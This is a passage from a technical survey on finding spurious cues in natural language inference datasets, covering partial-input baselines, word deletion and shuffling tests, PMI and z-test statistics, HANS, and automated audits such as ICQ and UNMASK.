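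The first test uses the logical labels and shows the model only the hypothesis. The hypothesis "not all" appears three times, as neutral after "some", as an entailment after "none" and as a contradiction after "all", so any answer is right once in three. The same is true of "some". For "all" and "none", two of the three labels are contradiction. The best possible score is therefore 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 of the 12 pairs. Always answering contradiction also gets 6, so seeing the hypothesis gives the model no advantage.

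The premise alone predicts the label better than the hypothesis alone. Two of the three pairs are neutral when the premise uses "some" or "not all", and two of the three are contradictions when it uses "all" or "none". The best premise-only model therefore gets two pairs right for each quantifier, or 8 of 12 in total.

| What the model sees | Logical labels | Pragmatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers contradiction) | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
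| Hypothesis quantifier | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Premise quantifier | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Both quantifiers | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

A model could therefore score 67% on the logical labels without reading the hypotheses, so 67% is a better baseline than the 50% it would get by always guessing the majority class.

With the pragmatic labels, neither sentence alone improves on the majority class, so the set passes the test. But a model that always answers contradiction scores 83% while missing both pairs where an implicature is an entailment. Passing this test therefore doesn't make the overall accuracy informative, and the dataset's maker should report accuracy on those two pairs separately.

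Each combination of two quantifiers occurs exactly once, so a table with 12 rows gives the right answer every time. Comparing the quantifiers is legitimate, since a competent reader does the same, but the reader knows what "some" and "all" mean before seeing the dataset. A model trained on 80 of the 100 paradigms can learn the 12 rows from the answers. The other 20 paradigms repeat those rows with new nouns and verbs, so the model could score 100% on them without having known anything about implicature before training.

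This is why nobody should split such a set into training and test data and report the result as a model's ability. Keeping each paradigm entirely on one side of the split doesn't help, since all the paradigms have the same 12 combinations. Splitting the set to run a partial-input baseline is fine, because that result is about the items.

### Patterns that need both sentences

The 12-row table also shows what partial-input baselines can't detect. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case by adding a meaningless code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

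| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in the premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in the premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A model given both code words can score 100% without using the sentences.

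To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of its earlier errors. BERT scored 88.3% with the full premise.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct. The most similar training items were about children smiling at cameras, so "camera" together with "crying" predicted a contradiction.

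Feng and colleagues count the extra word as an artifact because it looks useless to people. That seems right for "camera", but not for every item. If the last noun is "dog" and the hypothesis is "There is an animal", the word supports a legitimate inference. People would have to label the same reduced items to find out how much of the 4.5-point gain may come from artifacts.

High scores are also easy to overinterpret. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, point out that a model that could ignore the premise may still use it. They chose SNLI items that simple models had answered correctly, kept each hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field. In the new one, the ox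 is carrying her across the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, correctly labeled an average of 73% of these 300 edited items. If it had relied only on the hypothesis, it would mostly have repeated the old label and been wrong. The result was similar on 300 items from a related task. So the model used the premise, even though its training data was full of cues.

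However, RoBERTa didn't always use the premise successfully. It scored 91% on the unedited test set, but its accuracy on the edited items ranged from 90% on contradictions changed to entailments to 42% on neutral items changed to entailments. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, and the model may have kept treating that detail as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed it.

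Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". This is an important correction for someone analysing a model, but a high baseline still gives dataset builders a reason to repair the data, because a good score on the dataset could come from the cues, the inference or a mixture.

### Removing word classes

Another approach is to damage both sentences and see how much a model's accuracy falls. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted one class of words at a time from MultiNLI, such as all the nouns or all the verbs. BERT's results without nouns were:

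| Nouns deleted from | BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.7% |
| The training data only | 80.7% |
| The test data only | 69.8% |
| Both | 73.4% |

Talman and colleagues argue that the sentences make almost no sense without nouns, so a model that still gets 70% right must be relying on cues. On the first part of Adversarial NLI, deleting nouns from the test data reduced RoBERTa's accuracy much more, from 73.8% to 43.7%. Talman and colleagues take this as evidence that Adversarial NLI is the better dataset. It may well be, but the two tests also used different models, and the premises in Adversarial NLI are much longer.

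The remaining words sometimes still support a reasonable inference, which weakens the argument. For example, BERT correctly labeled as contradiction a damaged pair with the premise "To be sure, not all are." and the hypothesis "Every single is a." A person who saw only these fragments might well give the same answer, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". Talman and colleagues report no human labels for the damaged pairs, so we can't tell from their results whether BERT used cues or made reasonable guesses from the remaining words.

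For a dataset about one phenomenon, the maker can work out in advance what each deletion should do:

| Original pair | Deletion | What remains | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some skateboards tipped over" → "Not all skateboards tipped over" | Nouns | "Some tipped over" → "Not all tipped over" | None, because the implicature is intact |
| The same pair | Quantifiers and "not" | "Skateboards tipped over" → "Skateboards tipped over" | The model can't recover the label |
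| "Ada did not buy a laptop" → "Ada did not buy a MacBook" | Nouns | "Did not buy a" → "Did not buy a" | The model can't recover the label |

A high score is therefore a good sign in the first row but suggests a cue in the second or third. If the expected effect isn't obvious, the dataset's maker can ask a few people to label 100 damaged items and compare the model's accuracy with theirs. If the people get 60% right and the model gets 62%, there is little reason to suspect a cue, even if always guessing the most common label would score only 33%.

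The model should also train on items with words removed, for the same reason as in the partial-input procedure. BERT's accuracy on items without nouns rose from 69.8% to 73.4% when its training data also had no nouns. Talman and colleagues attribute the rise to greater reliance on cues, although the model may just have adapted to incomplete sentences.

### Shuffling the words

Shuffling puts the words of each sentence in random order without removing any. On the first part of Adversarial NLI, it cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 35.5%, close to guessing. When Talman and colleagues shuffled groups of three words and kept the order within each group, RoBERTa still scored 49.4%. They contrast these results with earlier work in which BERT did fairly well on shuffled versions of the GLUE tasks, which include MultiNLI.

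Shuffling is most useful when word order decides the label. ScoNe's six conditions, for example, differ in how many negations there are and which of them apply to the swapped word. If a model knows how "horse" and "racehorse" are related and can count negations, but can't tell what each one applies to, it gets four of the six conditions right, or 67%. These are the condition without negation, one of the two with a single negation, and two of the three with two negations. A clearly higher score on shuffled items would suggest that the items contain a cue or that the model had put the words back in order.

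For "some" and "all", shuffling is nearly pointless. "Over skateboards some tipped" is still easy to understand.

Current models may cope well with scrambled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models worked reasoning for difficult mathematics problems with all the words shuffled, and they still extracted the right answer 62–90% of the time. When random words replaced the original ones, they did so less than 3% of the time. Extracting an answer is easier than judging an inference, because the answer may appear in the reasoning as a single number. Still, a high score on shuffled items is weaker evidence of a cue than it was in 2021. Replacing the premise with random words is a safer way to remove its content.

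Talman and colleagues recommend at least four checks for a new NLI dataset: a hypothesis-only baseline, deleting word classes, shuffling, and swapping the premise with the hypothesis. The swap is the hardest to interpret because the right label afterward depends on how the dataset defines contradiction.

### Testing prompted models

Most diagnostic sets have no training data, and people usually test models on them by prompting, so the obvious shortcut is to prompt a model with the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports this test for two versions of Google's Gemma model. Their F1 scores were 77–88% with the premise and 21–29% without it. The paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts, because the scores without the premise are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

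That conclusion is too strong. A model that sees no premise may reasonably answer "neutral" almost every time. If the three labels are equally common, always giving the same answer results in an average F1 of about 17%. Scores of 21–29% could therefore mean that the models mostly repeated one answer, whether or not the hypotheses contained cues. Publishing how often each model gave each label would help to settle this.

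A prompted model also hasn't had a chance to learn the dataset's own patterns. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) has a related problem, because it trained its hypothesis-only models on a different dataset. They did much worse than models given both sentences, and the paper concluded that its own items have no hypothesis-only artifacts. But models trained this way can only find cues that the two datasets share.

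Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, offer a better method. They work on questions about images and videos, but the method carries over to NLI:

1. Divide the test set into five parts, keeping items made from the same words or passage together.
2. Train a model on the hypotheses and labels of four parts, and test it on the fifth. Repeat until every part has been the test part once.
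3. Prompt the same model, without this training, to label the same hypotheses.
4. Subtract the second score from the first. The difference is what the model learned from the set itself.

The split should keep items that share a hypothesis in the same part. In the "some" and "all" paradigm with logical labels, for example, the hypothesis "Not all skateboards tipped over" occurs once with each label. If two of the copies are in the training parts and the third is in the test part, the model learns only the two wrong labels for that hypothesis. This can push the score below chance and hide a cue.

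Brown and colleagues tested a model without images on two benchmarks. Before training, it scored almost the same on both, 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on MMStar. After training, its score rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that prompting alone would not have revealed. VSI-Bench uses templates, and its answers follow patterns. For instance, more than half of its counting questions have the answer "2".

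The opposite happened on MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of factual knowledge. Training changed the model's score by less than a point, but GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, probably by using its existing knowledge.

Patterns found by training on a template-based NLI set can matter even for a model that never trains on that set, because people can generate training data with the same templates once the benchmark is public. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions generated this way for VSI-Bench, a video benchmark. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent progress was possible without the video.

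The two scores are most useful together:

| Trained on other parts of the set | Prompted only | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the majority class | Near the majority class | These models found no usable cue in the hypotheses |
| High | Near the majority class | The set has its own patterns, which a model can learn |
| Near the majority class | High | The prompted model used world knowledge, or has seen the items before |
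| High | High | A common cue such as negation, knowledge, or both |

The third row assumes that the prompted model is stronger than the trained one, as GPT-4o was on MMMU. With only a few hundred items, the trained model may also score low because it had too little to learn from.

When a prompted score is high, the model's written reasoning can help explain it. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but the models often tried to infer the missing question. On the science questions, when a model tried this and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question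 83% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's success with part of the input removed doesn't always mean the test is flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) accordingly flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer doesn't match the real one. This makes sense for a science test, where reconstructing the question takes some knowledge of science. It is too lenient for a test of presupposition or monotonicity, because a model can guess the label from what it knows about judges or dogs without reasoning about either phenomenon.

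Reading the reasoning is useful even so, because the fix depends on which cue the model used. If a model writes that a hypothesis "sounds like an added detail", the wording needs to change. If it writes that judges usually know what they dismiss, the maker can choose a less predictable fact. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its answer, so it helps to change the suspected cue in a few items and check whether the answer changes too.

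## Measuring which words and surface features predict the label

A partial-input baseline can show that the hypotheses alone predict the labels, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. To find them, the dataset's maker can count how often each word occurs with each label. Raw counts are hard to interpret, because common words have large counts with every label and rare words often occur mostly with one label by chance. Researchers have therefore used several measures to identify the words that predict a label.

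### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

A PMI of zero means that the word gives no information about the label, and a positive value means that the word and the label occur together more often than expected. If the labels are equally common, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by the share of their occurrences that have the label.

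Gururangan and colleagues used PMI to find the cues behind their hypothesis-only results. In SNLI, "sleeping" and "cat" point to contradiction. "Cat" probably appears because many of the photos show dogs, so a caption about a cat is an easy way to write something false. In MultiNLI, "because" and "popular" point to neutral. None of the top words appears in more than 8% of the hypotheses with its label, so the hypothesis-only classifier must have combined many cues.

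PMI doesn't account for how much evidence there is. A word that occurs once appears with only one label, so it gets the highest possible score. To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which moves the scores of rare words towards zero. That works for half a million pairs, but in a diagnostic set of 1,000 items it would hide almost every association between a word and a label.

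### Productivity and coverage

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, distinguished how reliable a cue is from how often it is available. In the task they studied, a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses the assumption that connects them. One item pairs the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly with the reason that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

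They define three quantities for a cue such as the word "not":

- Applicability is the number of items in which the cue appears in one of the two options but not the other.
- Productivity is the share of those items in which the option with the cue is right.
- Coverage is the applicability divided by the total number of items.

Across the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Someone who always picked the option with "not", and guessed when that rule didn't apply, would score 0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% = 57%. On the test items alone, where the productivity was only 52%, the same rule would score about 51%. The strongest single word was therefore nearly useless on the test set. BERT still scored 71% in its best run when it saw only the two options, so it must have used other cues as well.

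With the full items, BERT's best score was 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao argue that cues explain the whole score. They start with the 71% BERT scored on the options alone, then add the gains from including the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). This sum is not very convincing, because each figure is the best of 20 runs, and BERT's median score fell when either the reason or the claim was added to the options.

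Their second experiment is much stronger. They gave each item a mirrored copy with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so every pair of options appeared twice with opposite answers. A model that uses only the options must score exactly 50% on this set. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

The task's makers missed the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reported that simple models did no better than chance and concluded that models couldn't solve the task by looking at words and phrases. According to Niven and Kao, that paper had mirrored only the training items, which removed the cues the models would otherwise have learned.

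For an NLI dataset, a word's applicability can be the number of items whose hypothesis contains it, and its productivity can be the share of those items that have the word's most common label. If the three labels are equally common in the dataset, a word with productivity above one third could help a model predict the label.

### The z-test

Neither PMI nor productivity shows whether an association could be due to chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard significance test for this:

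z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for three balanced labels. A larger z is stronger evidence that the word and the label are associated.

When many words are tested, some will have large values of z by chance. If 500 words each appeared 12 times and had nothing to do with the labels, about six of them would have at least nine occurrences with the same label. Gardner and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 500 words tested at 0.01, the significance level for each word is 0.00002, which requires a z of about 4.1.

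Suppose a dataset has 3,000 items, 1,000 for each label. One word appears in 400 items, 180 of them labeled entailment. Another appears in 12 items, nine of them labeled entailment.

| Measure | Word seen 400 times | Word seen 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| PMI (base 2) | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| PMI after adding 100 to every count | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Productivity | 45% | 75% |
| Coverage | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| z | 4.95 | 3.06 |
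| Above 4.1 | Yes | No |
| Extra right answers from guessing by this word | 47 | 5 |

PMI ranks the rare word first, although that word's pattern could easily be due to chance. The z-test flags only the common word. The last row shows how many more items a model would get right by answering "entailment" whenever it saw the word, compared with random guessing. Even for the common word, the gain is only 47 items in 3,000, or 1.6 points of accuracy. Because a statistically significant cue may add little accuracy, a report should give both z and the number of items gained.

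The threshold depends on the number of tests. If the maker tests every word against all three labels, there are 1,500 tests, and z must exceed about 4.35. For SNLI, Gardner and colleagues corrected for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, which gives a threshold of about 4.96. The common word in the example would fall just short of that threshold.

Computing a z-statistic for each word and label in SNLI revealed many more associations between words and labels than a PMI ranking suggests. "For" and "to" had the highest z-statistics for neutral, probably because crowd workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose. "There" had the highest for entailment. These words are only slightly more common with one label than with the others, but they occur so often that chance can't explain the difference.

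To see whether models pick up such weak cues, Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest z for each label. They gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for high-z words than for low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

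### Small sets and large sets

Most diagnostic sets are much smaller than SNLI, so a strict threshold makes it easy to miss real cues in them. The table shows how uneven a word's distribution across labels has to be before the test flags it, again with three labels and 500 words.

| Occurrences of the word | Smallest share with one label that the test flags |
|---|---|
| 60 | 58% |
| 400 | 43% |
| 2,000 | 38% |
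| 10,000 | 35% |

If a word occurs 60 times, 34 of them (57%) with entailment, the test does not flag it, although a model could use the word to get more than half of those items right. If the process that produced the items pairs a word with entailment half the time, the test would detect this in only about one in eight sets with 60 occurrences of the word. A word with fewer than ten occurrences cannot be significant on an exact version of the test, even if it always has the same label.

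Finding no predictive words in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that there are none. The maker can test fewer words by choosing the risky ones in advance, such as negations, quantifiers and the words in the annotators' instructions. With 20 words instead of 500, the threshold falls to about 3.3, and the smallest detectable share for a word that occurs 60 times falls from 58% to 53%. Combining related words also helps, because "no", "never" and "nobody" may each be too rare to test but common enough as a group.

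Large sets have the opposite problem, which Gardner and colleagues illustrate with a simple model of a biased writer. Two labels are equally common, and the writer discards a fraction r of the sentences in which a certain word goes with the second label. Among sentences containing that word, 1 − r with the second label remain for every one with the first, so the first label's share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, the share is about 56%.

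Collecting more sentences from this writer doesn't change the 56%, but it makes the bias detectable. With a threshold of 4.1, the word becomes significant at about 1,400 occurrences. A large dataset will therefore nearly always have some significant words. Comparing the number of flagged words in two datasets is fair only if the samples are the same size.

### Which associations are spurious

Once the test has flagged a word, the dataset's maker has to decide whether it is a problem. Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, every association between a single word and a label is spurious, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. The word "amazing" usually indicates a positive film review, but a competent reader wouldn't rely on it alone, since the review might say that the film was far from amazing. A dataset that lets a model rely on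 that word alone partly measures how people write reviews.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard is almost impossible to meet and treats very different associations alike. His example is a set of short reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". The sentiment depends on the verb ("was" or "wasn't") and the adjective, but not on the food. For no part of the sentence to predict the sentiment, three things must hold:

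- Reviewers praise pizza as often as they praise other food.
- Negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Exactly half of all the reviews contain a negation.

The last condition is the least realistic. If one review in ten contains a negation, 90% of the reviews with a positive adjective like "delicious" are positive, even if the reviewers are unbiased.

Eisenstein proposes asking whether a label changes when someone replaces a word associated with it. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, so an association between "pizza" and positive reviews is spurious and may well disappear in another group of reviewers. Replacing "delicious" with "greasy" changes the sentiment, so that association reflects what the word means. Making this distinction requires knowing the task, because no one can tell from counts alone which words the label depends on.

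Eisenstein's position seems right for text that people wrote for other purposes, since nobody can balance every word in a natural corpus. But the maker of a diagnostic set chooses the sentences and can often balance the few words that matter most, so Gardner and colleagues' standard is a useful target there, even if it is too strict as a definition.

### When the trigger word is the cue

The dispute matters in practice when a word essential to the phenomenon also predicts the label. "Some" in the premise does this in the IMPPRES pairs for scalar implicature. Each paradigm has three pairs with "some" in the premise, and two of them are neutral under the logical labels. Across 100 paradigms, 200 of 300 such pairs are neutral, which gives a z-score of about 12.

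This association is legitimate by Eisenstein's criterion, because replacing "some" with "all" in the premise can change the label. But a model could still use the word to guess the label. The maker can't remove the word without removing the phenomenon, so a better fix is to add pairs that contain "some" but have a different label. For example, "Some skateboards tipped over" entails "At least one skateboard tipped over" under both definitions.

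(The z of 12 itself means little here, because the 100 paradigms aren't independent observations.)

A word can also be essential to the phenomenon without predicting the label. In the monotonicity set MoNLI, each word swap yields one entailment item and one neutral item, so the word "not" gives no information about the label on its own. Removing it from both sentences still reverses the labels.

| | The word predicts the label | The word doesn't predict the label |
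|---|---|---|
| The label should depend on the word | "Some" in IMPPRES premises: keep it and add pairs with other labels | "Not" in MoNLI: nothing to fix |
| The label shouldn't depend on the word | A first name that mostly appears in entailments: redistribute it | A first name spread evenly over the labels: nothing to fix |

Negation in a hypothesis is harder to classify. Eisenstein notes that interest in spurious correlations grew partly because negation predicts contradiction in NLI, but his criterion doesn't count negation as spurious, since removing a "not" usually changes the label. For a diagnostic set, it is more useful to ask whether a model could use the word to predict the label without making the inference being tested. If it could, the word needs to be balanced across labels even though it is meaningful.

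### Cues that span both sentences

Counting single words can't detect cues that depend on comparing the premise with the hypothesis, the best known of which is word overlap. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. A model that answered "entailment" whenever this happened would be right on about 96% of those items, but they make up only 3% of the dataset.

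McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this cue in MultiNLI's training data. They distinguished three rules a model might learn, each a special case of the one before:

| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
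| an unbroken string of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

About half of the 261 exceptions to the first rule have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A model could handle these by adding a second shortcut to the first.

McCoy and colleagues then built a test set called HANS, in which overlap gives no information about the label. Every hypothesis fits one of the three rules, but only half are entailed. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". HANS has 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates, with ten templates per rule. The only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction.

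They also ruled out some other explanations for a low score. The nouns are all people who could plausibly do or undergo the actions, so the answer can't be guessed from common sense. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, such as "believed" followed by a clause, the verb occurs at least 50 times in that construction in MultiNLI's training data.

The four models they tested had all trained on MultiNLI:

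| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed pairs | HANS, non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1–3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1–2% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 93–96% | 2–11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 4–16% |

BERT answered "entailment" for almost every pair in HANS. Splitting its accuracy by label shows this, whereas its overall accuracy of about 55% could be mistaken for guessing. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT got every pair wrong.

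HANS is also harder for people than MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right, even after the researchers excluded more than half of them for failing simple checks, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so they probably weren't using the overlap rule.

The rule applies to 2,419 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. That seems too few to explain such a large effect, but partial overlap is a much more common cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK* that in 39% of MultiNLI's entailed pairs, the number of shared words is more than half the word count of the shorter sentence. Pairs with this much overlap are more likely than others to be entailments. Dataset makers should therefore measure the proportion of words shared, not just count complete matches.

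Training can remove the behaviour, but it can also teach the model a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like HANS to the training data, BERT scored 100% on HANS. When they left out the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, apparently because it had learned that passives are never entailed. Stronger pretraining also helps. In Ravuru and Srivastava's runs, BERT scored 52% on HANS after ordinary MultiNLI training and RoBERTa scored 74%.

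The same kind of check reveals a serious weakness in the presupposition pattern used for "Jo's cat", in which "Jo has a cat", "Jo doesn't have a cat" and "Amy has a cat" each keep the same label under all five premises. Three rules that have nothing to do with presupposition give the right labels:

1. If the hypothesis contains a name that isn't in the premise, answer "neutral".
2. Otherwise, if the hypothesis contains a negation, answer "contradiction".
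3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

These rules get all 15 target pairs right and all four controls wrong, because "Jo's cat yawned" has no new name or negation but is never entailed. Without the controls, a model could get a perfect score by comparing names and looking for "doesn't". Adding the neutral hypothesis "Amy doesn't have a cat" wouldn't break the first rule, so the set also needs neutral hypotheses about Jo, such as "Jo has a dog", and premises that mention Amy without saying she has a cat.

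### Automated audits

Checking individual words and a few suspected patterns takes little time, but it finds only what the dataset's maker thought to look for. Several tools are meant to make the search broader or easier to repeat.

*Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) presents ICQ, which checks seven types of feature: individual words, sentiment, tense, negation, word overlap, named entities and spelling mistakes. For each feature, ICQ collects the items that have it and scores how uneven their labels are. It lowers the score if the unevenness differs between the training and test data, because a cue that doesn't carry over to the test set can't improve a model's results there.

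The highest-scoring features in SNLI were "sleeping", "no" and "because", and the top five in MultiNLI were "never", "no", "nothing", "any" and "anything". ICQ has the same weakness as PMI, because it doesn't account for chance beyond requiring five occurrences. If the score uses label shares, as the published percentages suggest, the word seen 12 times in the earlier example would score about 9% and the word seen 400 times only 0.7%.

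ICQ has two tests of whether a model uses a cue. The first compares the model's accuracy on items with and without the cue. On MultiNLI, accuracy was higher on items with "no" than on items without it, by 19 points for fastText and 20 for ESIM, but only one for BERT. This comparison is rough, since the items with "no" might be easier. The second test avoids this problem by balancing the labels among the test items that contain the cue, then checking whether the model still favours one label. For items with "no", fastText and ESIM answered "contradiction" even more often than the training labels would suggest.

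*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster audit that uses six features of a text: the number of negations, whether the text begins with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied they are. A simple classifier learns to predict the label from these features. The result is the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random item from one class above a random item from the other, where 0.5 is chance.

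The AUC was 0.641 for MultiNLI and 0.591 for SNLI. The highest AUC in their comparison was 0.973, for HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and made-up answers. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone was almost enough to predict the label.

SNLI has weaker cues than MultiNLI by this measure. But Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model was much more accurate on SNLI than on MultiNLI, probably because many of SNLI's cues are content words like "sleeping" and "outdoors", which none of the six features captures. A low AUC therefore rules out very little, although a high one is a clear warning and points to a cause. Namjoo and colleagues say the same about their method, which they also use to choose items for removal.

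Their main example shows that an audit can't determine what counts as spurious either. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the AUC was 0.715, mostly because true answers contain more negations. They point out that "no" is often the natural reply to a misconception, but they still want the imbalance removed because a model shouldn't be able to score well by preferring negative answers.

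Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK, from August 2026, uses a language model to suggest the features. It works in four steps:

1. The language model reads unlabelled items and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any item.
2. The system repairs faulty programs and merges duplicates.
3. It tests each pattern's association with the labels on one part of the data, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps only the patterns that hold up on another part.
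4. A second language model edits the pattern out of some items without changing the correct label, and the system measures how much a trained classifier's prediction changes.

The language model proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI items, and the system kept ten, five of which are in the table. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The last column lists the classifiers that passed Ravuru and Srivastava's test for using the pattern.

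| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's items | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis has a negation word | contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | BERT and RoBERTa |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, and "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | BERT only |
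| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association in the data doesn't mean a model uses it, but the last row, which they base this on, is weak evidence for it. Editing out the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than the 6.8 points for the row above. The pattern also occurs in only 1% of contradictions, at most about 17 of the 5,000 items, so there may have been too few cases for a significant result.

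They also tried film reviews, where the system found words like "excellent" and "stupid". Editing these words out while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. They say this confirms that the last step separates meaningful words from shortcuts. But an edit that keeps a review negative will often replace one negative word with another, so BERT's predictions would probably have changed little whether or not it relied on such words.

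UNMASK's main advantage for a dataset maker is that it can find patterns in length, structure or the relation between two sentences. However, its descriptions of these patterns can be inaccurate. UNMASK describes one pattern as contradictory absolute terms in the premise and hypothesis, but the program for that pattern only checks whether exactly one of the sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". The maker should read a pattern's program and a few of the items it selects before changing the dataset.

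### Testing while the items are being made

A cue is easiest to fix before the dataset is finished. Sugimoto, Onoe and Yanaka (2023) did this for *JAMP*, a Japanese dataset about inferences involving time. They built templates from an existing set of problems written by linguists, filled them with words from a dictionary that lists verbs with the nouns that go with them, and generated equal numbers of items for each label a template allows.

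During generation, they ran Gardner and colleagues' z-test and changed the vocabulary or the template when a word was too closely associated with a label. Some of the original problems tied a particular word to one label, so they wrote new templates for those. In the finished training data, only one word, "いた" (a verb ending used for past states and ongoing past actions), was above the threshold, and only slightly. In an earlier English dataset about time, many words were above it.

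Sugimoto and colleagues ran the final test on a sample of 100,000 training items. This suggests a way around the low statistical power of small datasets. If a program generates the items, the maker can test 100,000 trial items, fix the templates and then generate the few thousand needed. The final items need a test too, because later selection can introduce new associations with the labels. In JAMP, for example, the researchers removed about 40% of the test sentences as unnatural or otherwise unsuitable.

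The z-test can still miss a large cue if it counts the words of both sentences together, as Gardner and colleagues' analysis of SNLI appears to do. One JAMP template pairs a premise like "Ellen achieved her goal within six years" with a hypothesis that has a different number of years. The label is entailment if the hypothesis gives at least as many years as the premise, and neutral otherwise.

Suppose a program fills this template with whole numbers of years from 1 to 9, making all the possible pairs for each label equally likely, and produces as many entailments as neutral items. The number 9 then behaves like this:

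| Where "nine" occurs | Share entailment | Share neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | 9% | 91% |
| Hypothesis | 100% | 0% |
| Either sentence, counted together | 50% | 50% |

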